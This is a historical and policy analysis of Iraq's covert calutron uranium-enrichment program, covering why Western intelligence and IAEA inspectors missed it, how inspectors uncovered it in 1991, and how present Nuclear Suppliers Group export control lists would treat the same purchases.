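Some of these signs would have been much stronger together. Hundreds of tonnes of copper conductor could go into generators, and large blocks of iron could go into presses. A buyer who wants both in such quantities is probably building dozens of large water-cooled magnets, which few customers need outside a calutron plant or a major accelerator laboratory. The transformers at Tarmiya would then have shown where the magnets were going. However, the copper came from Finland, at least some of the iron apparently came from Austria, and the builders were Yugoslav. None of these countries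 belonged to NATO, and no single licensing office saw all three orders.

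## Why did no one recognise the signs?

Before the 1991 war, Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium and presumed it wanted a bomb. They expected it to use gas centrifuges. Iraq did have a serious centrifuge program from 1987, but its calutron program was older and further along, and the agencies did not know about it.

### What the agencies believed

In September 1990, a month after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee assessed Iraq's nuclear programme for ministers. It judged that without significant outside help Iraq would need at least three years to set up a plant for bomb material, and another year to make enough for one device. It expected a stockpile of three or four weapons to take at least a year more, which meant 1995 at the earliest. The committee assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges, but Iraqi engineers finished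 installing the first eight calutrons at Tarmiya that same month.

According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), American intelligence agencies judged in November 1990 that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. This was a weak inference, since a state that hides its program tries to leave no such evidence, and the same agencies had predicted in 1979 that Iraq would prefer to work covertly. After the war they learned that the program went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization", and they were surprised by, among other things, the range of enrichment methods Iraq had pursued.

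In a 1992 passage that Erkman and colleagues quote, Albright and the journalist Mark Hibbs wrote that Western agencies had been "fully aware" that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium but had "missed the calutron effort completely". They said the agencies had concentrated on the centrifuge work, which matched methods then in use in several developed countries.

The agencies did better at estimating when Iraq could have a bomb. The British estimate implied a first device in late 1994 or after. Albright's reconstruction, once he allows for machines that did not work as designed, also puts the first bomb's worth of calutron uranium between 1993 and 1995. The committee may therefore have had roughly the right date for a program it did not know existed. But inspectors and air forces needed to know the enrichment method to work out where to look.

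### The calutron's reputation

Many experts thought the calutron was obsolete as a way of making bomb material. The American physicist Krass wrote in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (1983) that it "is no longer considered a viable process for this purpose". Gsponer later shortened this to "no longer a viable process", which hides that Krass was also reporting a general opinion. Krass and three Dutch colleagues wrote the book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They meant it for journalists, diplomats and policy analysts, the people who might have spread a warning.

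The case against the calutron rested on its low output. At about 100 milligrams of uranium-235 a day, one machine would need more than 400 years to collect a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Oak Ridge had shown that hundreds of machines could do it, but only with enormous amounts of money and electricity. Krass thought the Americans would never have taken the calutron so far without an overwhelming desire for a bomb before the end of the war.

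The centrifuge looked much more dangerous than the calutron. A few hundred modern machines, in a building of a few thousand square metres, could make enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons a year. The designs were secret, but Pakistan had already obtained most of the information through espionage. Western agencies therefore had good reasons to watch for centrifuges, and Iraq gave them another reason from 1987.

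The book's facts were largely right. The problem was its view that a process with commercial promise usually has military promise too. The calutron was an exception, since no power company would have bought fuel from one, yet it had already supplied the uranium for a bomb. Elsewhere, Krass and his colleagues suggest that the early nuclear powers all chose gaseous diffusion, which they call "almost grotesquely inefficient", because those governments wanted weapons urgently and preferred a technology they knew would work. Iraqi scientists reasoned in much the same way when they ranked the calutron first in 1981, but the book does not consider that a new state might do so.

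The wartime figures also understated what a modern calutron could do. By the design figures, one of Iraq's first-stage R120 machines would have collected, on average, this much uranium-235 a day:

4 × 0.15 A × 213 g × 0.0071 × 0.55 ≈ 0.5 g

The Iraqi design output per machine was five times the figure in the SIPRI book. An analyst who applied the old figure to Tarmiya's 70 first-stage machines would have expected about 2.6 kg of uranium-235 a year, compared with about 13 kg under the Iraqi design. In practice the Iraqi machines did worse than the old ones. In November 1990, their best month, the eight running at Tarmiya collected about 25 milligrams a day each.

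It is harder to show that intelligence agencies dismissed the calutron for the same reasons. RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (1991), a letter by the American energy analyst Amory Lovins to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asserts that the United States assumed Saddam Hussein would not use calutrons because they were old and inefficient. Lovins thought that government experts were asking how they themselves would make a bomb instead of how Iraq could. The Los Angeles Times' *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, an opinion article from July 1991, likewise argues that intelligence agencies and academic specialists had been watching modern methods. Neither piece cites an official who admitted this.

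Davis and Kay are better placed to judge, because their inspection teams worked partly from intelligence that governments supplied. They call the oversight "a major prewar intelligence error" and blame national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. They also report that some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had staked so much on an unpromising method, even after inspectors had begun to understand its role. By then the specialists had the evidence, so their doubts must have come largely from their existing beliefs about calutrons. Davis and Kay do not name them or say whether any worked for a government.

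None of the declassified assessments shows an agency considering the calutron and rejecting it. The unpublished American studies of the late 1970s show that some Americans understood the danger in general, but there is no sign that their conclusion reached the people who wrote about Iraq.

### Uncontrolled parts and scattered orders

Calutron parts were on no control list, and according to Davis and Kay any research laboratory could buy them. The Los Angeles Times article went further, arguing that iron cores and copper wire were so common that governments could never control their export. This is fair for plain iron but less convincing for the hollow copper conductor and the stable high-voltage power supplies, which were specialised products.

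An exporter who needs no licence does not have to tell any government what it is selling, to whom, or for what purpose. The gap in the export control lists therefore left officials without this information and without the power to refuse a sale. They might not have used the information well, since American officials required no licence even when a furnace maker itself warned of a possible nuclear use in Iraq.

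Most sales left no official record, so nobody could easily add them up across companies and countries. Intelligence officers identified part of Iraq's network of buyers, but they started from the companies they knew, which mostly served the missile, arms and centrifuge programs. The documented orders for calutron parts went mainly through state enterprises and a European intermediary, so even a complete file on the known network might not have included the iron and the power supplies.

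Even an analyst with complete, pooled purchasing records would have had to connect large magnets with uranium enrichment by calutron. Freudenreich and Gsponer both knew of the Iraqi questions from the 1979 CERN visit, but only Gsponer thought of uranium, mostly because the two had read different things.

### The limits of IAEA inspection

Critics blamed the IAEA for missing the calutron prototypes at Tuwaitha, a site its inspectors visited regularly. Davis and Kay reply that safeguards covered only declared material. They add that there is no record of any NPT member requesting a special inspection in Iraq or supplying information that called for one.

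The IAEA's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, which were the most likely to have such information. Kay, a former IAEA director of evaluation, and Davis write that governments would not have offered the agency intelligence in the past and that it would probably have rejected any they did offer. Jon Jennekens, the agency's former head of safeguards, complained after he retired that the Americans and British had caught Iraq trying to import high-precision timing devices but never told the IAEA's staff. He was probably referring to the Heathrow sting of 1990.

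The IAEA relied on intelligence services to tell it about secret programs. In Iraq, the services had no information about calutrons, but they had evidence that Iraq was trying to buy what it needed for a nuclear weapon. If they had shared that evidence, and if the agency had then used its right to a special inspection at Tuwaitha, inspectors might have found the calutron prototypes while looking for something else.

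Iraq also cheated inside a reactor that the inspectors were checking. From 1988 it put fuel into a dummy bundle from its Soviet-built reactor that was meant only for display. It secretly made and separated about 3 grams of plutonium this way, and it got another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. A bomb takes kilograms, and the accounting system was meant to detect much larger losses, but Iraq had learned that it could deceive inspectors in a place they visited.

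The limits of safeguards explain fairly well why the IAEA found nothing, but not why the intelligence agencies failed. Analysts in Washington and London were free to look at any site in Iraq, declared or not, and still did not recognise Tarmiya as a calutron site.

### Western policy towards Iraq

The United States leaned towards Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War (1980–1988). Davis and Kay think that both this and the IAEA's annoyance with Israel after the bombing of Osirak may have made things easier for Iraq. In 1993 Albright put more weight on policy than he and Hibbs had a year earlier. He wrote that Western governments had not aggressively pursued leads about Iraq's nuclear work or seriously impeded it during the 1980s, and that before the invasion of Kuwait they had known enough to justify some kind of intervention.

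This explains well why governments did little with the warnings they had. The Commerce Department stayed away from a CIA meeting on Iraq early in 1989, after the war with Iran had ended, so the reluctance outlasted its original reason. But acting on every warning would still not have revealed the calutrons, because the warnings concerned other programs. Agencies may have put less effort into finding new sites because Iraq was a low priority, though the published evidence does not show how much less.

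A stricter policy could nevertheless have slowed the program, even without anyone knowing it existed. The United Nations embargo of August 1990 slowed it this way: because it covered ordinary industrial goods, it stopped the last copper deliveries and ended the Yugoslav building contract at Tarmiya. Refusing to sell advanced machine tools to Iraqi arms factories in the 1980s might have had a similar effect, since al-Radwan and al-Ameer, the two main makers of separator parts, belonged to a state enterprise that also did military work. Western governments did not want to go that far during the war with Iran.

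### Did governments know?

Gsponer doubts that there was an intelligence failure at all. In their collection, Erkman and colleagues conclude that Western governments never effectively tried to stop Iraq's program, and infer that its existence was useful to them as a tool of foreign policy. Gsponer and Hurni suggest in a chapter that the inspections after the war may have been a "cover-up operation" in which governments used the IAEA to hide how much they had already known.

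He finds it hard to believe that only he and a few others had noticed Iraq's interest in calutrons, since the program cost more than $10 billion by his estimate and employed at least 10,000 people. He also thinks it implausible that the most important discoveries depended on two defectors. He argues that the American government must have had detailed knowledge in order to win countries over to the war, and he sees President Bush's repeated suggestion that Iraq was months from a bomb as further evidence of this.

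Gsponer traces the possible motive to Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor. He argues that the bombing did Israel serious political damage, so later governments would have waited for an unmistakable case before using force. A small experimental plant would not have been enough, and Iraq began to install large calutrons only around 1989. Iraq then invaded Kuwait, which may have been the mistake Western powers were waiting for. Gsponer offers this as a possible explanation and has no document or witness to support it.

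The program's size is Gsponer's best argument that it should have been noticed. Davis and Kay estimate that it employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, more than Gsponer assumed. But most of these people probably knew only their own part of the work, since Iraq apparently hid the program's purpose even from the factories that made the parts. In 1990 Gsponer assumed that the world would have known if Iraq had made much progress, and the same assumption misled the American analysts.

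President Bush could have given his warnings without knowing about the calutrons. In September 1990 the British committee had also considered whether Iraq might have ordered a crash program to build one untested device, which would have meant diverting nuclear material. Iraq had ordered such a program the month before, using reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. A politician who wanted to stress the danger could have had the possibility of such a program in mind.

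The internal assessments are stronger evidence against Gsponer. In a secret assessment, British analysts assumed that Iraq used only centrifuges. After the war, the committee responsible for it acknowledged having lacked intelligence on the nuclear program and said that the electromagnetic route had made the most progress. The DIA's talking points of April 1991 were for a briefing by the chairman of the US government's joint committee on atomic intelligence, yet they omit Tarmiya from the nuclear sites known in 1989 and 1990. If Western governments knew about the calutrons, they hid it from the officials who wrote their secret assessments. A very small group could have kept the secret, but it could then hardly have used the knowledge to persuade other countries to fight, as Gsponer supposes it did.

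Washington also had a motive to reveal any secret uranium plant it knew about. Photographs of one would have been most useful in the autumn of 1990, when it was seeking support for a war, yet it produced none. Tarmiya was not an obvious priority when the bombing began, and the first aircraft to hit its main building had been diverted from another mission.

These objections do not refute Albright's milder charge that governments knew a good deal about Iraq's general aims and chose not to act. The evidence for that charge comes mainly from Iraq's other programs, especially the centrifuge program.

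### The centrifuge program as a comparison

Iraq's centrifuge program allows a rough test of these explanations. The same government ran it, and it bought from the West in the same years. But centrifuges were the method Western agencies expected, and control lists covered much of what the program needed. If the calutrons went unnoticed mainly because they were obsolete, Iraq should have had far more trouble buying for the centrifuges.

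Investigators stopped some of Iraq's orders in early 1990, but inspectors later found a great deal that had got through. Davis and Kay list maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for centrifuge rotors, along with carbon-fibre rotors and flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled tubes. All were controlled, and Iraq had them "in abundance" from many Western suppliers, though not necessarily from the original manufacturers.

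Iraq had also imported 300 tons of aluminium tube, enough for the outer casings of 2,500 centrifuges, and iron cores for 10,000 centrifuge motors. These materials arrived years before Iraq could have used them, and the plant it planned to start in 1994 needed only 1,000 centrifuges.

Some of this equipment plainly showed its purpose. One flow-forming machine came with tooling made for the job, and an electron-beam welder with a special fixture to hold rotor tubes. The IAEA's report on its eighth inspection concluded that such fixtures "remove most doubt as to the intended uses". Some manufacturers may not have known that Iraq was the customer, but the inspectors were sure that the intermediaries did. None of the known calutron suppliers had such clear evidence of what their products were for, except possibly the Italian company that made ion source pieces.

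| | Calutrons | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Method that Western agencies expected | No | Yes |
| Main equipment on control lists | No | Yes |
| Orders that governments blocked before August 1990 | None known | Some parts from German and Swiss firms, early 1990 |
| What Iraq still obtained | About 90% of the copper for its production machines, over a third of Tarmiya's iron, all its pumps | Designs, rotor materials, machines, casings for 2,500 centrifuges |
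| What analysts made of the main site | Tarmiya: possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, during the war | Furat: general industrial facility |
| State of the program in January 1991 | Eight production machines running badly | One test machine enriching uranium |

The row on the sites is the most surprising, because American planners misidentified Furat, where Iraq was making centrifuges, even though they had been expecting centrifuges for more than a decade.

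### How much did obsolescence matter?

The comparison with the centrifuge program suggests that the calutron's obsolescence explains most of the surprise in 1991 but a smaller part of Iraq's success in buying parts. If the agencies had taken calutrons seriously and governments had put the parts on their control lists in 1982, the centrifuge case suggests that the most likely result would have been more suspicion, more arguments between departments and some blocked orders. A large share of the goods would still have arrived. Weak enforcement let Iraq equip a centrifuge program that everyone expected, so the missing controls on calutron parts probably made less difference than they seem to.

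The comparison between the centrifuge and calutron programs is imperfect. Centrifuge buying was intense for only about three years, so investigators had less time to notice it, and German specialists gave that program help that the calutron program did not have. Much of the calutron equipment also came from different countries. The shared timing is still some evidence against policy as the reason agencies knew about the centrifuge program and missed the calutrons, since the same governments tended to favour Iraq in both cases.

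Expecting a method can also produce false alarms. The WMD Commission found that after the Gulf War, American agencies still thought Iraq would most likely return to centrifuges. When the agencies learned in 2001 that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA decided the tubes were for centrifuges, though the Energy Department's experts thought rockets more likely. Analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes were best explained by Iraq's work on 81-millimetre rockets and that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Watching for calutron purchases in the 1980s would have raised similar false alarms, because factories buy iron, pumps and graphite for many other reasons.

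Obsolescence deserves more weight than the comparison gives it, mainly because of the size of a calutron plant, which needs far more iron, electricity and chemical equipment than a thousand centrifuges do. Lovins thought that even a working plant could pass for a metallurgical or electrochemical factory, but that disguise would have been less likely to fool an analyst looking for calutrons. Such an analyst should have found Tarmiya easier to spot than Furat.

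## How was the program found?

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American intelligence agencies had a hint that Tarmiya might be a nuclear site, but they did not believe it. Kay (1993), in *Eye on Supply*, a talk he gave after leaving the inspections, calls the hint "very low-grade human intelligence." Photo interpreters saw no security fences, anti-aircraft guns or power lines at the site and took it for an industrial complex of the kind common around Baghdad. Analysts listed it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, and planners made it a secondary target.

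### The strike on Tarmiya

Early in the war an American pilot with weapons left over from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building. The Americans photographed the damage two days later. According to Kay, the pictures showed five huge cranes, more than a hundred people and objects like "giant frisbees" coming out of the wreckage. Davis and Kay describe hundreds of people removing equipment.

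Nobody knew what the objects were, but Iraq's effort to save them made the building look important. Kay cites a military rule that when an enemy does something puzzling in wartime, it is best to destroy the target first and work out what it was later. Heavy raids then destroyed Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, which had been linked to Tarmiya because its buildings were identical. If the Iraqis had left the magnets in the rubble for a few weeks, Tarmiya might have stayed a secondary target.

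Kay's talk is more reliable on the order of events than on the numbers. For example, he put the military exclusion zone around Tarmiya at 50 km, but the site is 45 km from Baghdad, so a zone that size would have included the capital.

### Inspectors look for centrifuges

Resolution 687 of the UN Security Council, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA inspect it. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons, then admitted on 27 April that it had some. The IAEA set up a small Action Team to run the inspections. Thorne (1992), a former member of the team, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that one of its first aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge program. Governments had given the team this lead, so the inspectors began by looking for centrifuges rather than calutrons.

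The first mission, of 34 people under the IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos, reached Iraq in mid-May. At Tuwaitha, bombs had hit every important building. The Iraqis had also stripped the ruins, wrecked some of them further and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover the traces. One ruin, building 80, had a power supply of 7.4 megawatts, far too much for its size and declared purpose, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). Two magnets lay on a heap of debris. The Iraqis said they had used the building for research on plasmas and ion sources, for making magnets and for a future cyclotron. This was close to the truth, since ion sources and magnets are the main parts of a calutron.

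Inspectors visited Tarmiya on 20 May. The Iraqis said they had made transformers in its main hall, but the hall had no equipment for winding coils or shaping metal. It did have a huge power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets.

Accounts differ on what the visitors concluded. Davis and Kay write that the first team ruled out centrifuges and missiles. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, Perricos recalls that the group returned with the view that Tarmiya was a chemical plant and "nothing to do with nuclear". The group did not recognise Tarmiya as a calutron plant, but it brought back many photographs.

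### The defector and the Oak Ridge chemist

While the first team was in Iraq, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer in a huge electromagnetic separation project. Davis and Kay do not name him, but they write that his testimony made Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat much easier to understand. He is the first known source to tell outsiders directly which method Iraq was using.

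In the Action Team's offices in Vienna, Perricos watched a veteran of the wartime calutrons sort the Tarmiya photographs into two piles. One showed the big hall, where he said Iraq would have enriched uranium to 5%, and the other showed a smaller building for enriching it further. "This is the typical set up, what we did at Oak Ridge," he said. The interview transcript spells his name "Gugul", but he was almost certainly John Googin, a chemist who started work in 1944 at Y-12, the Oak Ridge calutron plant. A biographical article from Y-12 credits Googin with quickly recognising the Iraqi sites from inspection photographs. He was right about the two stages, though Iraq had hoped to exceed 5% in the first.

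Perricos describes this as the moment when the inspectors understood Tarmiya. In Thorne's less dramatic account, information about an electromagnetic program surfaced between the first and second missions, and experts from the wartime project evaluated the photographs while studying that information. Googin may therefore have been looking for calutrons before he saw the pictures. If so, he confirmed the defector's story rather than discovering the method independently. His experience still mattered, because inspectors had walked through the same buildings without recognising their purpose.

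The Y-12 article says that missiles then destroyed the sites Googin had identified, but American aircraft had bombed both sites months earlier.

### Chasing the magnets

Immediately after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed the Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha. Over the following weeks they repeatedly buried, uncovered and moved such objects. American observers counted more than 20 discs on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxes under tarpaulins. The discs were the poles of calutron magnets, so the second mission, which arrived on 22 June, became a hunt for them.

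On 23 June the inspectors went to Abu Ghraib, a military camp west of Baghdad where they knew the Iraqis had taken the equipment. Guards refused to let them in, but the inspectors photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. The guards turned them away again on 25 June, according to a caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage*, an archive of press photographs. After protests from the UN, the inspectors got in on 26 June and found the camp empty.

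An American satellite had followed the discs to another camp six miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992). Washington sent a coded message through Bahrain to Kay, who now led the team. Kay later said that American agencies were giving raw intelligence to people without security clearances.

Until then the inspectors had always given the Iraqis at least six hours' notice. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at the second camp, near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry again, but let some of them climb a water tower inside the fence. From there they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through a rear exit. Two inspectors drove some 30 km around the camp and onto a motorway, where they caught up with the convoy. Many of the loads were only partly covered. Iraqi security men fired at the inspectors, stopped them and searched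 them, but the inspectors kept the film.

The photographs showed a convoy carrying coils, magnet poles and vacuum chambers. When the UN asked to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one at Fallujah. The inspectors spent two days recording that it did not carry the items in the photographs.

The second team had meanwhile found more evidence in buildings at al-Hamath, next to Tuwaitha. An Iraqi officer said that two empty halls there had been used for truck maintenance, and the Iraqis later called them a machine shop. Neither use explained the power supply of more than a megawatt, the large cooling system or the missing sections of concrete floor. One of the overhead cranes was strongly magnetised. The team concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

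The inspectors saw a great deal of dual-use electrical equipment in warehouses and on trucks. The IAEA wrote that none of it was proof by itself, but that the total was unusual and could have served an electromagnetic program. By then the inspectors knew which method to look for, so they had much more reason to connect the goods than a customs officer who saw them before the war would have had.

In its report of 11 July, the IAEA correctly concluded that Iraq had an undeclared electromagnetic enrichment program, but it misjudged the program's progress. The inspectors thought that Tarmiya had never run and was still 6 to 18 months from starting up, but eight separators had been working there. For Tuwaitha, they assumed five machines, each making a gram of highly enriched uranium a day for up to two years, and put the maximum output at 3 kg, about 400 times the 7.3 grams that Iraq later declared.

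### Iraq's declaration

In early July a delegation that included Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, went to Baghdad to press for a full declaration and left without one. On 7 July, with a third team in the country, Iraq handed over a list of equipment and its locations. It admitted to electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment but maintained that it had complied with the NPT. Davis and Kay date the admission to May 1991 in one passage, which must be a slip because elsewhere they place it after the chase at Fallujah.

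Iraqi staff then gave the inspectors drawings of the calutrons, held seminars on them, and helped recover the convoy's loads from the desert. Most of the equipment had come from Tarmiya. The Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the iron was too thick.

Iraq had already made false declarations, so the inspectors needed other evidence to check the new one. The fourth team visited the factories that had made the separator parts. It found that their possible production rates matched the quantities Iraq had declared, according to a report the United Nations circulated to the Security Council. This made a large hidden stock of calutrons unlikely, though it could not rule out a few hidden machines.

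Inspectors had also been taking swabs and samples since May to look for traces of uranium, especially uranium with unusually little uranium-235, the waste that a separator leaves behind. The results were not yet available when the IAEA identified the program in July, so particle analysis played no part in the initial discovery.

Some later samples from Tuwaitha contained uranium enriched to 93%, far above anything Iraq said its machines had produced. Iraqi officials said the only such uranium they had ever had was fuel for their French-built reactor. They suggested that a disgruntled citizen had planted the traces. The IAEA thought this explanation highly unlikely. Others suspected laboratory contamination, and the agency sent new samples to three countries, according to a 1992 article by Albright and Hibbs in the digest from CNS. The IAEA finally estimated that Iraq had made no more than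 a few grams of weapon-usable material, which suggests the traces did not come from a hidden plant.

### The records in Baghdad

Through the summer, Iraq still denied that it had meant to build a weapon. It had kept moving its records, and the inspectors had found almost no documents at any site. In September, Kay returned with 45 specialists to look for the files of Petrochemical-3, the cover name of the weapons program. A senior Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building and room where the files were kept.

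At dawn on 23 September the team entered a design centre in Baghdad and found reports on an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a core of uranium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The next day it found personnel and purchasing records in buildings across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Some members left with papers and hard disks under their clothes. Iraqi security forces then held the team in a car park for four days. The inspectors read documents to their headquarters over a satellite telephone until the two sides agreed to copy the papers jointly, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

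The papers linked the weapons program to a site called al-Atheer, which inspectors had already visited. In October, Iraq admitted to weapons research and then to al-Atheer's role in it. Inspectors found such sites hard to recognise even in person. Kay recalls an inspector from an American weapons laboratory who insisted that al-Atheer could not be a bomb plant, because its rooms would not have met American workplace safety rules. When inspectors found a bunker for testing weapon components, several scientists thought it had too few instruments to be genuine. Kay's colleagues took them to old American test sites, which had been just as simple.

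The seized records also included the monthly progress reports that Albright later used to correct the inspectors' first estimates of the calutrons' output.

The main facts about the calutrons had been known since 1991, but Iraq had kept back a great deal. In August 1995 another insider, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons program, defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, and outsiders learned some of the rest, including the crash program of 1990.

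### Tracing the suppliers

American officials had hoped the Baghdad papers would include a master list of foreign suppliers. In December 1991, with translation still under way, the IAEA reported that the papers seemed to contain only limited purchasing data. The inspectors therefore worked back from the equipment to identify its manufacturers.

The clearest example is the iron for the R120 magnets. The inspectors had the European foundry's drawing of its rough castings, and in Iraq they obtained two drawings of finished magnet cores. One showed a solid core and the other a "sandwich" core, which presumably explains why the foundry's second order had included half-pieces. They also found a complete magnet near Tarmiya. The drawings and the magnet showed how rough castings from Europe had become parts of a calutron.

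Other evidence exposed the program, and the purchasing records then helped the inspectors reconstruct it. The inspectors could not have found the program from those records alone, because only the Iraqi drawings explained what the iron was for, and they got the drawings after the program had been exposed.

The foundry's records supported Iraq's account that it had bought rough iron abroad and finished it at home. They covered only the foundry's own sales, so they could not confirm how much iron Iraq had bought in total.

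The IAEA also identified the makers of much of the general-purpose equipment at the nuclear sites, and planned to pursue only those that seemed to have provided specific services there too. This sensibly limited the work, but it favoured the centrifuge investigation, where some machines had custom-made fittings. Most calutron suppliers had sold ordinary goods, so they were less likely to face further questions.

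Albright and Hibbs reported that Western companies and governments pressed the UN to withhold suppliers' names. The IAEA gave a different reason for secrecy, saying that early disclosure could harm its investigation. In December 1991 it named 13 companies after inspectors had found their equipment in Iraq. Albright and Hibbs noted that much more equipment had reached the country, including "unfinished calutrons from Germany". These may have been the rough iron cores that passed through a German port.

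## Would today's control lists catch the same purchases?

While inspectors were still tracing Iraq's suppliers, the suppliers' governments began rewriting their export rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had published a list of controlled nuclear equipment in 1978. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a history of the group by its own members, describes the group as inactive between 1978 and 1991. Iraq made its calutron purchases in those years.

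### The dual-use list of 1992

The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a second control list, for dual-use goods, in Warsaw in 1992. Two years earlier, a committee of the NPT review conference had asked suppliers to coordinate their controls on goods that the treaty does not mention. It later emerged that an NPT member had bought dual-use goods not covered by the group's guidelines and used them to build equipment that the guidelines did cover. The group's own history does not name the country, but Iraq had done this with its calutrons.

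Officials call the 1978 list the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. It covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. Its descriptions are illustrative, so a government can also apply it to equipment they don't mention. The dual-use list covers only goods that meet its exact descriptions. Members add goods to it only if they consider them both "significant" and "controllable". Its first version had some 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London treaty-verification organisation.

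Neither list is legally binding. Each member writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, and they have agreed not to approve a similar sale without first consulting the country that refused. They have no such procedure for sales they approve.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including every country known to have sold Iraq parts for the calutrons. China, which supplied rough machined parts, joined in 2004.

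Another decision from Warsaw would not have hindered Iraq. The members agreed to supply trigger-list goods to non-nuclear states only if those states accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and Iraq had accepted them as an NPT member. In 1994 the group added a principle that, whatever treaties the buyer has signed, the exporting government must be satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

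### The entries for calutrons

The trigger list in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) now has a chapter on electromagnetic enrichment plants. It covers ion sources with a total beam of 50 milliamperes or more, collectors for enriched and depleted uranium, vacuum housings, and magnet pole pieces more than 2 metres across. Iraq's production machines far exceeded these minimums. Each R120 had four sources designed for 150 milliamperes each, which together came to twelve times the minimum, and Iraqi factories had lathes that could finish poles 4.5 metres across. The larger prototypes at Tuwaitha would also have met them.

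The chapter lists power supplies for ion sources and magnets separately. The trigger list covers a high-voltage supply if its maker designed it for an ion source, it can run continuously at 20,000 volts and one ampere, and it holds its voltage to better than 0.01% over eight hours. The dual-use list, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023), has a similar entry with a looser voltage limit of 0.1%, and it applies whatever the supply was designed for. In an R120, a 0.1% change in voltage would move the beam by 1.2 mm, less than a tenth of the gap between the two beams.

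The dual-use list also covers complete separators, including those for isotopes of other elements, because a machine that can separate lead isotopes one mass unit apart can also separate uranium isotopes, which are three units apart. The minimum beam current is again 50 milliamperes. According to a note in the list, a single 50-milliampere source cannot make more than 3 grams of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium. At that rate, one source would need more than 8,000 years to make the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon.

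The dual-use list also covers vacuum pumps with an inlet at least 38 cm wide that meet requirements for pumping speed and final vacuum.

The IAEA published the latest revisions of both lists on 21 April 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reported only one change from its 2025 meeting. It concerned turboexpanders, machines that cool gas and can help produce heavy water.

### The list that applied only to Iraq

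The Security Council went much further with Iraq itself. Resolution 687 of April 1991 barred it from having nuclear weapons, material for them or the means to make either. Resolution 707, in August, stopped almost all its other nuclear work, apart from the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Resolution 715, in October, approved an IAEA plan for long-term monitoring. A fifteen-page annex to the plan listed items that Iraq could not have at all, or could have only for permitted purposes. It was broader than any earlier nuclear export control list.

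In 1996, Security Council resolution 1051 added a requirement that both Iraq and the supplier's government notify inspectors of listed imports, according to the UN's *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*. If only one side reported a sale, inspectors had a reason to ask about it. The list also became far more detailed, and the nuclear section of the Council's *Goods Review List* (2002) takes up about ninety pages.

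In the 1980s, no outsider had Iraq's purchases recorded in one file, and this system was designed to create that file. Few countries would accept such a system voluntarily, but Iraq had lost a war, and the Council imposed it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, using powers that bind every member state. The list's own effect is hard to judge because the embargo and the inspections were in force in the same years. The Council lifted the nuclear restrictions in 2010.

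Iran later came under a similar arrangement. After the 2015 nuclear agreement, a country that wanted to sell Iran goods on the group's lists had to seek approval through a UN procurement channel. The group received briefings on this channel from 2016 to 2025.

### Catch-all rules

Governments cannot list every product that might help a bomb program, so they also have catch-all rules. These require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or its government has told it, that they are for a weapons program. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added such a rule to its guidelines in 2004, although the United States and the European Union already had their own. Under the version in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), members should require authorisation for goods that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity.

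It is slightly unclear whether the catch-all paragraph covers iron for a secret enrichment plant. The guidelines define nuclear explosive activities and enrichment plants outside safeguards separately, and the paragraph mentions only the first. A government could still argue that the iron is "in connection with" a bomb, and American regulations explicitly cover both activities.

A greater difficulty is that somebody has to know or suspect the real use. Iraq's known suppliers of magnet iron and copper apparently did not, and their governments knew too little to warn them.

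A supplier's suspicions are also of little use if it raises them only with the buyer. In 1989, 22 members of Iraq's centrifuge program took a course at Interatom, a German company. Albright recounts that an Interatom official noticed their sensitive questions and raised the matter with one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful.

A catch-all rule would have been more useful in two other cases. When the New Jersey furnace maker raised its worry in 1989, American officials would have had the power to demand a licence. If Hamza's account of Degussa and Leybold is right, the rule would have obliged the two companies to go to the German authorities because of what they knew about the uranium foundry.

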